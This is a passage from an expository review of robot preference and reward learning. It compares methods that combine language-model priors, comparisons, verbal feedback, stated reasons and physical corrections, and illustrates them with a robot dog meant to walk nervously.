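| Simple four-legged robot running | 5.99 | 8.54 | 9.35 | 12.04 |
| Humanoid running | 3.67 | 6.16 | 8.31 | 9.23 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that ICPL cuts the number of comparisons by a factor of at least 30. On the walking and running tasks, most of this saving comes from the language model's existing knowledge. Thirty reward functions it wrote without feedback did better than 15,000 comparisons on all three tasks. Feedback, which here came from a formula instead of a person, then added a smaller improvement. Running forward is a common task with a well-known kind of reward, so the model may have needed little help. The scores are the best from five complete experiments, so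 a single run would usually do worse.

Five volunteers then gave the feedback on five of the tasks. Their choices improved the score by an average of 18.4 per cent over no feedback, compared with 27.4 per cent for the formulas. Much of the volunteers' average came from a flying robot task, which improved by 55.4 per cent, while the humanoid and one of the robot hands improved by only about 1 per cent. Yu and colleagues left out the robot dog task because people could not tell from the videos whether the dog was following its speed commands.

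A task without a scoring formula is closer to the problem of a nervous walk. Yu and colleagues asked for a humanoid that jumps like a real human. The robot usually lifted one leg and pushed off with the other, which is technically a jump. *ICPL* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, describes a volunteer who passed over this jump in the first round and picked a robot that seemed to be trying to use both legs, although it never left the ground. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the humanoid bent both legs and lowered its upper body before jumping. The volunteer had recognised a promising movement in a failed attempt that a height formula would have scored at zero.

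Twenty other people compared a video of ICPL's jump with one from reward functions written without feedback, and 17 preferred ICPL's. If they had all chosen at random, ICPL's jump would have received 17 or more votes about once in 800 attempts. But the vote is stronger evidence about these two jumps than about whether ICPL reliably produces better ones, because the videos came from very few training sessions.

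With ICPL, the robot dog's owner would wait several hours for each new set of videos, because every round trains new policies. With LGPL, the owner would see a new walk almost at once. ICPL makes more sense when the existing controller cannot produce the wanted movement, for example if a nervous walk should include trembling and none of the five parameters controls it.

### Keeping the instruction in the calculation

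LGPL uses the instruction to choose the candidates and then ignores it. Nothing in its formula keeps the estimate near the gaits that the language model proposed, which is why the invented owner who wanted a fast walk could send the speed to its limit. Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein (2025), in *MAPLE*, use the words as a prior and combine them with the person's choices by Bayes' rule:

P(ω | choices, words) ∝ P(choices | ω) × P(ω | words)

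The Bradley–Terry model gives P(choices | ω). To compute P(ω | words), the program uses several sets of weights that a language model generates from the instruction. The closer ω is to these sets on average, the higher the probability the program gives it. As the person answers more comparisons, the answers can outweigh the instruction.

MAPLE's ω is a list of weights on concepts such as safety, speed and scenery, not gait settings. Mahmud and colleagues tested MAPLE on planning car routes and on a simulated household robot that moves around a grid. Simulated users gave an instruction in everyday language and then made comparisons. The table shows the results after five comparisons, beside those of B-REX, which uses only comparisons. "Extra cost" is how much worse the chosen route or plan was by the user's true preferences.

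| Source of the prior | Routes: choices predicted | Routes: extra cost | Household: choices predicted | Household: extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No language (B-REX) | 79% | 0.66 | 82% | 1.40 |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 0.22 | 87% | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 87% | 0.29 | 83% | 3.90 |
| Mistral-7B | 85% | 0.34 | 92% | 0.67 |

For routes, every language model cut the extra cost by about half or more. The advantage in predicting choices shrank as the number of comparisons rose towards 30, as one would expect from a prior. An instruction helps most when the user has answered only a few questions.

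The language model also got the relative importance of the concepts nearly right from the words alone, and further comparisons hardly improved its estimate. Words alone did badly in the robot dog results, and the difference probably lies in the instructions. MAPLE's simulated users asked for things like a safe and scenic route without much concern for speed, which names the concepts and roughly how much each one matters. They resemble an owner who can talk about gait, speed and pitch rather than one who can only say "nervous".

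MAPLE is also designed to avoid questions the user cannot answer. Users can say that a comparison was too difficult, and a language model uses these remarks to pick an easier one from the most informative comparisons. In the route experiment, this raised the share of answerable questions from 43 to 58 per cent. The same idea could help the robot dog's owner, who might be able to compare two speeds but not two duty factors. However, the simulated users followed a fixed rule about which questions were too hard, and real people may be less predictable.

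### When the first guess is wrong

Relying on a language model's guess can be risky. On the household task, the extra cost with GPT-4o-mini's prior was 3.90, nearly three times as high as with no language. Mahmud and colleagues found that the model had inferred badly wrong weights for some of the instructions, and five comparisons were too few to correct them.

A prior does less damage if it is confident only about what the person conveyed. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, tested this with demonstrations instead of words. A person who shows a robot arm how to carry coffee may be careful around a laptop but ignore the distance from a bystander. A standard program draws conclusions about both from the demonstrations, then must use its first questions to correct the wrong ones. Merker and colleagues' program keeps what it learned about the laptop, assumes nothing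 about the bystander, and sets the weights of irrelevant objects close to zero. Its questions then focus on the bystander, where its uncertainty is greatest.

In simulation, this prior improved the result by 13.0 per cent on average after five questions and 11.3 per cent after ten. The largest improvement was 30.8 per cent, after four questions. Twelve people then tried each version of the program on two tasks, answering ten questions per task, and the learned reward was again significantly better with the more careful prior. Here the researchers specified which features had been neglected in the demonstrations. In the simulations, the program had to infer these features, and it sometimes discarded good information by mistake.

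The same approach should suit instructions. If the owner of the robot dog says "slowly and nervously", the speed is fairly certain to be low but the pitch is less certain, so the candidates should vary more in pitch than in speed. LGPL relies on the language model to guess how much to vary each parameter.

With enough comparisons, a program can recover even from a terrible prior. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, add a learned correction to an initial reward function:

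r(s, a) = r₀(s, a) + r′(s, a)

Here r₀ is the initial guess, which stays fixed, and r′ is a neural network that learns from comparisons. One test reversed the sign of a hand-written r₀, so that it rewarded the opposite of what it should. The robot arm still learned to succeed every time, because r′ learned to correct the error. But a program supplied the answers to the comparisons, and the standard training schedule for these arm tasks uses 5,000 of them. An owner who ranks four walks supplies too few answers to correct such an error.

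A good initial guess also protects against wrong answers. On a button-pressing task with 10 per cent of the answers wrong, the success rate was 16.0 per cent with comparisons alone and 91.3 per cent with an initial reward function written by GPT-5. With 15 per cent wrong, the rates fell to 2.3 and 48.7 per cent. This matters for the robot dog because an owner comparing similar walks will sometimes pick the worse one.

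Newer language models would probably propose better candidates than GPT-4 did, but as of October 2026 no published replication of LGPL seems to use one. The closest evidence is mixed. GPT-5's reward functions gave Cao and colleagues their best results on arm tasks where the program was given the objects' positions, but a walking quadruped learned more slowly with them than with a simple hand-written formula for keeping its body upright. Atasever and colleagues found that whether GPT-5.5 or Qwen 3.6 wrote the better walking specifications depended on whether the prompt prescribed the gaits. Outside robotics, *LLINBO* (2025) reports that a search over six or eight parameters went better when GPT-5 mini chose the starting points than when they were random, and in most cases better still when the program kept consulting the model during the search. However, the searches used standard mathematical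 test functions, so the model may have learned in training roughly where the best values lie.

Even a much better model will sometimes misinterpret an owner's instruction. The owner can't report this with a ranking, because four bad walks can produce the same ranking as four excellent ones. The owner therefore needs a way to report that none of the four walks looks nervous, and the program then needs to request new candidates instead of fitting ω to the least bad of the old ones.

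## Adding words to comparisons and corrections

An owner who has just ranked four walks may also have comments, such as "they're all too fast" or "the second was best because it hesitated". Because the owner has now watched the robot, these comments can add information that "walk nervously" did not contain. Researchers have built programs that learn from requests to change a movement in some direction, judgements on a quality the user names, reasons for a choice, and comments that explain a physical correction. All of these require the user to say something, but much less than a full description.

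### Asking for a change in one direction

Asking for a slower walk is easier than naming the right speed. *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (Yang, Jun and colleagues, 2024) presents a program that learns from such requests. The user watches one trajectory and types how it should change, for example "move farther from the stove".

The program first has to learn which differences between movements the words describe. Yang and colleagues trained it on pairs of trajectories, each pair labeled with a phrase describing how the second differed from the first. The labels don't indicate which trajectory users would prefer. If the arm moved faster in the second trajectory, the label could be "move faster" even if every user would want it to slow down.

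One neural network turns each trajectory into a list of numbers φ, and a language model called T5 turns each phrase into a list ψ of the same length. If these numbers are coordinates, φ is a point and ψ is an arrow. Training makes the arrow point from trajectory A towards trajectory B by minimising

L = −log σ(ψ · (φ_B − φ_A))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The dot product is large when the arrow and the difference between the trajectories point the same way. On new pairs, the arrow pointed to the correct side 85 per cent of the time in one simulator and 83 per cent in another.

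After training, φ + ψ is the point where an improved trajectory would lie, even if the robot has never performed one like it. The program treats the request as a preference for this imagined trajectory over the one the user watched, and applies the Bradley–Terry model to their scores, r(φ + ψ) and r(φ).

The program also learns from which change the user asks for. Someone who asks for more distance from the stove could have asked for more speed instead, so the requested change probably matters more to them. The program therefore samples other phrases ψ′ and trains the reward function to score φ + ψ above each φ + ψ′.

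Suppose an owner wants a robot dog to walk at 0.43 metres per second, sees it walk at 0.6 and says "slower". If the owner makes no mistakes, the target is below 0.6. Preferring a walk at 0.5 to one at 0.7 would have given the same information, so a request about speed is no more informative than a comparison that varies only speed. But the owner can also choose which quantity to mention. If the owner could ask for more or less of five quantities, such as speed, pitch, step frequency, body height and duty factor, there would be ten possible requests, and each could carry up to log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, compared with at most 1 bit for a comparison.

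The request conveys little about the size of the change. Training keeps every arrow's length close to 1, so "slightly slower" and "much slower" move the imagined trajectory about equally far. If the reward were a weighted sum, r = w · φ, "slower" after a fast walk and "faster" after a slow one would roughly cancel, even though together they show that the target speed lies in between. Yang and colleagues avoid this cancellation by using a neural network for r.

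Ten people compared the method with ordinary preference learning. They taught a robot arm to take a spoon from a hook above a stove while avoiding a pan, and gave 20 answers with each method. Afterwards they indicated which aspects of each they found satisfactory.

| Aspect | Satisfied with language | Satisfied with comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Time efficiency | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Convenience | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
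| Adaptability | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Participants took 11.3 per cent less time to answer in language than to compare trajectories, even though they had to type, because they watched one trajectory instead of two. They also gave higher ratings to the trajectories the program recommended after learning from language. But more people found comparisons convenient, perhaps because picking one of two options takes less thought than writing a sentence.

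The participants knew what to write about because their instructions mentioned picking up the spoon, avoiding the pan and adjusting the speed. The program's training data varied in the same three respects. The study therefore shows that people can give useful directions about qualities already named for them, but not how well they would do with a quality they had to identify themselves.

The journal version, *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025), uses information gain to choose which trajectory to show next. This helped in simulation. In a further study with ten people, participants rated the recommended trajectories slightly higher when the program used information gain than when it selected at random, but the difference was not statistically significant. The program had only 32 trajectories to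 choose from and showed 20, so the two methods must often have shown the same ones.

The robot dog's owner could use this method to ask for a slower walk. "More nervous" would work only if the training data included pairs of walks with that label, and the arrow would then represent the labellers' idea of nervousness. Hirota and colleagues leave vague requests such as "Be careful around that stove" to future work. TacStyle and the verbal corrections in Clark and colleagues' study had similar limits.

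To say "slower" after a single walk, the owner also has to compare it with an ideal they remember or imagine, which may be harder than comparing two walks.

### Naming the quality to judge

An owner might notice that two walks differ in rhythm without knowing whether a nervous dog should take quicker or slower steps. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) let the user name a quality, called an axis, and then pick the trajectory that is better on it. The user can judge the same pair of trajectories on several axes.

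Judging recordings on separate axes avoids forcing a choice when neither is clearly better overall. In one task, a robot arm moves toast from a tray to a plate with a spatula. In one recording it might pick up the toast with its gripper, which is unhygienic, while in another it uses the spatula but drops the toast. A person who has to pick the better recording overall must weigh hygiene against success. With separate axes, they can record that the second is more hygienic and the first places the toast better.

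The reward function takes the name of the axis, l, as input, so r(A | l) is trajectory A's score on that axis. The program fits these scores to the user's judgements with the Bradley–Terry model.

A single network handles every axis, so it can use its general knowledge of language to connect "speed", "fast" and "efficient". It then scores all the recordings on a chosen set of axes, and the policy learns to imitate each recording when given that recording's scores. After training, an operator requests high scores on the axes that matter and can change the request without retraining the policy.

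On four tasks with a real robot arm, the method outperformed the next best one by an average of 38 percentage points. Its advantage was less clear on a simulated task of putting objects into containers. It succeeded 84 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for a method that used the same number of judgements, all about overall quality, and the difference was within the reported uncertainty.

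Another simulated task tested whether the policy could combine qualities from different recordings. The robot had to put a nut on the right-hand peg quickly, but the training data showed it working quickly only with the left-hand peg. The policy trained with separate axes for speed and peg learned to use the right-hand peg faster than in any of the recordings, while the policy trained on overall judgements did not. Similarly, the robot dog's owner might like the posture of one walk and the quick steps of another without having seen the two together.

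Torne and colleagues collected far more than a handful of judgements, however. For the toast task, they collected about 1,477, covering 295 pairs of trajectories and 41 differently named axes. They report that each judgement took roughly 50 per cent less time than an overall comparison, because people watched a pair once and judged it about five times. If so, each pair still took about two and a half times as long as a single overall comparison.

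The axes people used also changed as the robot improved. For a robot learning to fold shorts, the annotator first judged whether each fold happened, and later judged wrinkles and alignment. This suits an owner who does not yet have a clear target, because they can add a quality when they first notice it. But the policy accepts only a fixed set of axes, so a new one cannot be used until the next round of training.

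An owner who can say only "more nervous" can still use this method by naming the axis "nervousness" and picking the more nervous walk each time, without knowing that pitch or step frequency is involved. The program then learns what nervousness means mostly from the choices and little from the word. The label is still useful if the owner also cares about something else, such as the dog not slipping, because it keeps the two judgements apart. The separate judgements do not settle how nervous the dog may look before it becomes too unsteady, so somebody still has to decide that.

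### Giving a reason for a choice

A person's stated reason for their choices can help a program decide between explanations that fit those choices. In the earlier example, an owner kept choosing the dog with the lower nose. The remark "because its nose is lower" would have been evidence that the owner was not choosing based on speed.

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, turned this idea into a training method. As in Yang and colleagues' method, one network represents a trajectory as a point φ and a language model represents a phrase as an arrow ψ. Here the phrase is the reason for the choice. The program splits φ into a part that lies along the arrow and a remainder at right angles to it:

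φ∥ = (φ · ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ

φ⊥ = φ − φ∥

The reward is φ · θ, where θ represents the description of the task, so it splits into two parts in the same way. Training makes the part along the arrow predict the choice. In the stricter of two versions, it also penalises any difference between the two trajectories in the remaining part of the reward:

L_eq = (r⊥(A) − r⊥(B))²

Suppose the first coordinate of φ represents a lowered nose and the second represents speed. The preferred walk is at (0.8, 0.9), the other is at (0.2, 0.3), and each coordinate has a weight of 0.5. The reason "its nose is lower" points along the first coordinate, which favours the preferred walk by 0.3 and so explains the choice. Speed also favours it by 0.3, which gives a penalty of 0.3² = 0.09. Training adjusts the network until speed contributes little to the difference in reward.

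Hwang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up the larger of two cubes. During training the larger cube was always red, so a program could succeed by learning to favour red. They then swapped the colours and measured how often the learned reward favoured the right trajectory.

| Robot's input and user's feedback | Colours as in training | Colours swapped |
|---|---|---|
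| Object measurements, choices alone | 95% | 60% |
| Object measurements, choices and reasons | 99% | 82% |
| Camera images, choices alone | 87% | 17% |
| Camera images, choices and reasons | 98% | 71% |

With camera images and choices alone, the reward did much worse than guessing after the swap, because it mostly favoured the red cube. Adding the reason "the cube is larger" corrected much of this. With object measurements instead of images, accuracy after the swap was still 78 per cent when only a quarter of the pairs had reasons, so users would not need to give a reason every time. But reasons did not help on every task. When the program learned four tasks together from object measurements, the strict version was slightly worse than choices alone at judging which cube the arm should pull.

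All the reasons came from a program that knew the true reward. People may instead give whichever reason is easiest to put into words, as Wilson and Schooler suggested. If the robot dog's owner chose a walk for its posture but said "because it's faster", the strict version would attribute the choice to speed and train the reward to ignore posture. Without a stated reason, the learning program would have treated both explanations as possible. It should therefore treat any stated reason as uncertain. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that people's reasons may be noisy, and suggest asking for them only when they are likely to be most useful.

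An earlier method, from *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024), also learned from what people left out. The researchers asked people which of two mushrooms they preferred overall, which they preferred on each feature, such as colour or smell, and which features mattered. Their program treats features a person does not mention as irrelevant to the choice, so it can create extra training examples by swapping the values of those features.

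Suppose the robot dog's owner prefers a trot at 0.4 metres per second with a pitch of 0.1 radians to a pace at 0.6 with a pitch of 0.3, "because it's slower". The program would conclude that the slower walk should still win if the two walks exchanged pitches, gaits or both. One answer has produced three more examples, and with m unmentioned features it would produce

2ᵐ − 1

The extra examples are correct only if the owner would have mentioned everything that mattered. If the owner also liked the lower pitch but had no word for it, all three examples would rest on a false assumption. The method has the same problem as a program that takes silence for approval, and it can repeat one error across several examples.

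Peng and colleagues tested the method with three groups of 12 people, who each answered 30 questions. The group that also described the important features provided better training data than the group that only compared mushrooms, especially when few features mattered. Describing the features did not significantly increase the reported difficulty or the time spent, although a study this small could easily have missed a moderate increase. Participants could name the features that mattered because the researchers had put the true reward function in front of them and had them practise calculating scores from it.

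### Explaining a physical correction

A user can also correct a robot without words by pushing it, but a push usually changes several things at once. If a driver steers a semi-autonomous car away from a traffic cone, the car may also leave the centre of its lane. The program cannot infer from the steering alone whether the driver wants to avoid cones or dislikes that lane.

Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, in *QuickLAP*, combine corrections with speech. Their reward is a weighted sum of features, such as distance from cones and position in the lane, and the program estimates the weights θ. A language model receives the user's remark, along with a description of the scene and the effect of the correction on each feature. For every feature, it judges whether the remark concerns it, how much the weight should change, and how confident it is. The program then updates each weight:

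θᵢ(new) = θᵢ + (σᵢ² ΔΦᵢ + μᵢ) / (Λᵢ σᵢ² + 1)

ΔΦᵢ is the change that the physical correction made to feature i, and μᵢ is the change in weight that the language model proposes. The variance σᵢ² is small when the model is confident. Λᵢ measures resistance to change, and is large for features that the remark does not concern. When σᵢ² is close to zero, the remark determines the change in weight, which is close to μᵢ. As σᵢ² becomes very large, the change approaches ΔΦᵢ/Λᵢ and is determined by the physical correction instead.

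Suppose the robot dog's owner presses down on its shoulders as it walks, which lowers its nose and slows it down. In invented units, ΔΦ is 0.6 for the lowered nose and 0.5 for slowness. Λ is 1 for relevant features and 100 for the others. If the owner says "lower your nose", the model proposes a change of 1 for the nose with fairly high confidence (σ² = 0.25) and no change for slowness (σ² = 9). If the owner says "more nervous", the model marks both features as relevant and proposes a change of 0.3 for each with low confidence (σ² = 9).

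| Owner's remark | Change in weight on a lowered nose | Change in weight on slowness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| "Lower your nose" | 0.92 | 0.005 |
| "More nervous" | 0.57 | 0.48 |

The specific remark removes nearly all the unintended change in slowness. The vague remark does little harm, leaving the result close to that of the push alone, but only because the model treated it as vague. A model with high confidence that nervous dogs move slowly would override the push.

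Abi Nader and colleagues report that QuickLAP reduced the error in the estimated weights by over 70 per cent in simulation, but the reduction varied widely between tests. In a driving scene with a cone and a puddle, the average error fell by 87 per cent compared with corrections alone, though with a large uncertainty. It fell by 56 per cent on a simulated robot arm and by about 21 per cent with 15 non-expert drivers.

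| Source of the update | Error, simulated arm | Error, 15 non-expert drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections alone | 0.102 | 0.58 |
| Language model's proposal alone | 0.043 | 0.57 |
| Both (QuickLAP) | 0.044 | 0.46 |

In the arm simulation, where the simulated users' remarks referred directly to the features in the reward, the language model's proposals were as good alone as combined with the corrections. Real drivers said things like "move to the right lane", which matched none of the features, and the proposals alone were hardly better than corrections alone. Combining the two was significantly better than using either alone. One driver said "stay away" while accidentally steering towards an obstacle, and the remark helped prevent the program from learning the wrong lesson from the steering.

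This is better evidence about the robot dog's owner than the mushroom study is, because Abi Nader and colleagues showed the drivers the desired behaviour instead of giving them a formula. The drivers had to turn what they had seen into words and movements. But they were conveying the researchers' choice rather than their own preference, and staying away from a cone is much easier to describe than nervousness.

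An owner can physically correct a robot dog by pressing its nose down, but can't easily push it into taking quicker steps while it walks. Even if the owner adds a suitable remark, the program can only adjust the weights on features it already has.

*Masked IRL* applies a similar idea to demonstrations. A language model infers from an instruction which parts of the robot's state matter, and training discourages the reward from depending on the rest. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) also identifies the features relevant to a user's preferences before learning a reward, according to Torne and colleagues' summary. Deciding what is relevant can reduce the number of demonstrations or comparisons a program needs. It can also remove a feature that the owner cares about but did not mention, and no further feedback would help while the program ignored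 that feature.

### When speaking is less work than choosing

Comparisons are the harder option for some users. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) studied ten adults with partial or complete paralysis, who had conditions such as spinal cord injury or stroke. The participants watched videos of a mobile robot fetching things in a kitchen, then expressed preferences about its speed, how often it should notify them and how far away it should stay.

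Each person tried three ways of doing this. In the first, a questionnaire, they selected a level for each parameter in seven situations. In the second, the comparison method, they chose between pairs of settings, with 153 pairs in total and a limit of 30 minutes. In the third, they watched the task in stages and commented freely, in speech or text.

| Method | Average time | Completed |
|---|---|---|
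| Questionnaire | 4 min 10 s | All |
| Comparisons | 30 min (limit) | About 41 of 153 |
| Free comments | 6 min 16 s | All |

Participants reported a much lower workload with free comments than with comparisons. They also found commenting less mentally and physically demanding than the questionnaire, although it took about two minutes longer. The lower demand is a strong reason to use language with people who tire quickly or use assistive technology to make every selection.

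The study's comparison method was unusually demanding because it asked about every pair. A program that chose its questions would need fewer, but possibly not few enough. If each parameter had three levels, there would be 27 combinations, and picking one for a single situation would take log₂ 27 ≈ 4.8 bits, or at least five comparisons. If a person's preferences in the seven situations were unrelated, the total would be 33.3 bits, or at least 34 comparisons, which would take 25 minutes at the participants' pace of about 44 seconds each. Someone who wants a slow robot in one situation probably wants a slow one in the next, so a good program could need fewer comparisons, though Shankar and colleagues did not test one.

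The comments did not have to supply all 33 bits, because a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, filled in the rest from the person's medical background and a framework that occupational therapists use to assess patients' needs. The comments averaged 73 words, and the shortest was four. The model wrote a default level for each parameter, along with exceptions such as keeping a greater distance when approaching the person's side. According to Shankar and colleagues, occupational therapists confirmed that the resulting rules were safe and reflected the users' preferences. But a person who says four words has left most of the decisions to the model, so a low workload does not by itself show that the robot has learned what that person wants.

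Language worked well here partly because there were only three parameters, each with an everyday name. Most people know how to say that a robot is too fast, too close or too talkative. The levels were also coarse, so "slower" could often identify the right one. People could fill in their preferred levels on the questionnaire in about four minutes, which suggests they could probably state most of what they wanted directly.

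The robot dog's owner could do the same with a version that had only three speeds and three body heights. "Too fast" and "a bit lower" might be enough, and ranking four walks would be unnecessary. If the robot had ten pitch settings and the owner didn't know that pitch matters, the owner would have nothing to enter in a questionnaire and little to add in a comment. The robot would have to show the owner more walks to find out what makes one look nervous.
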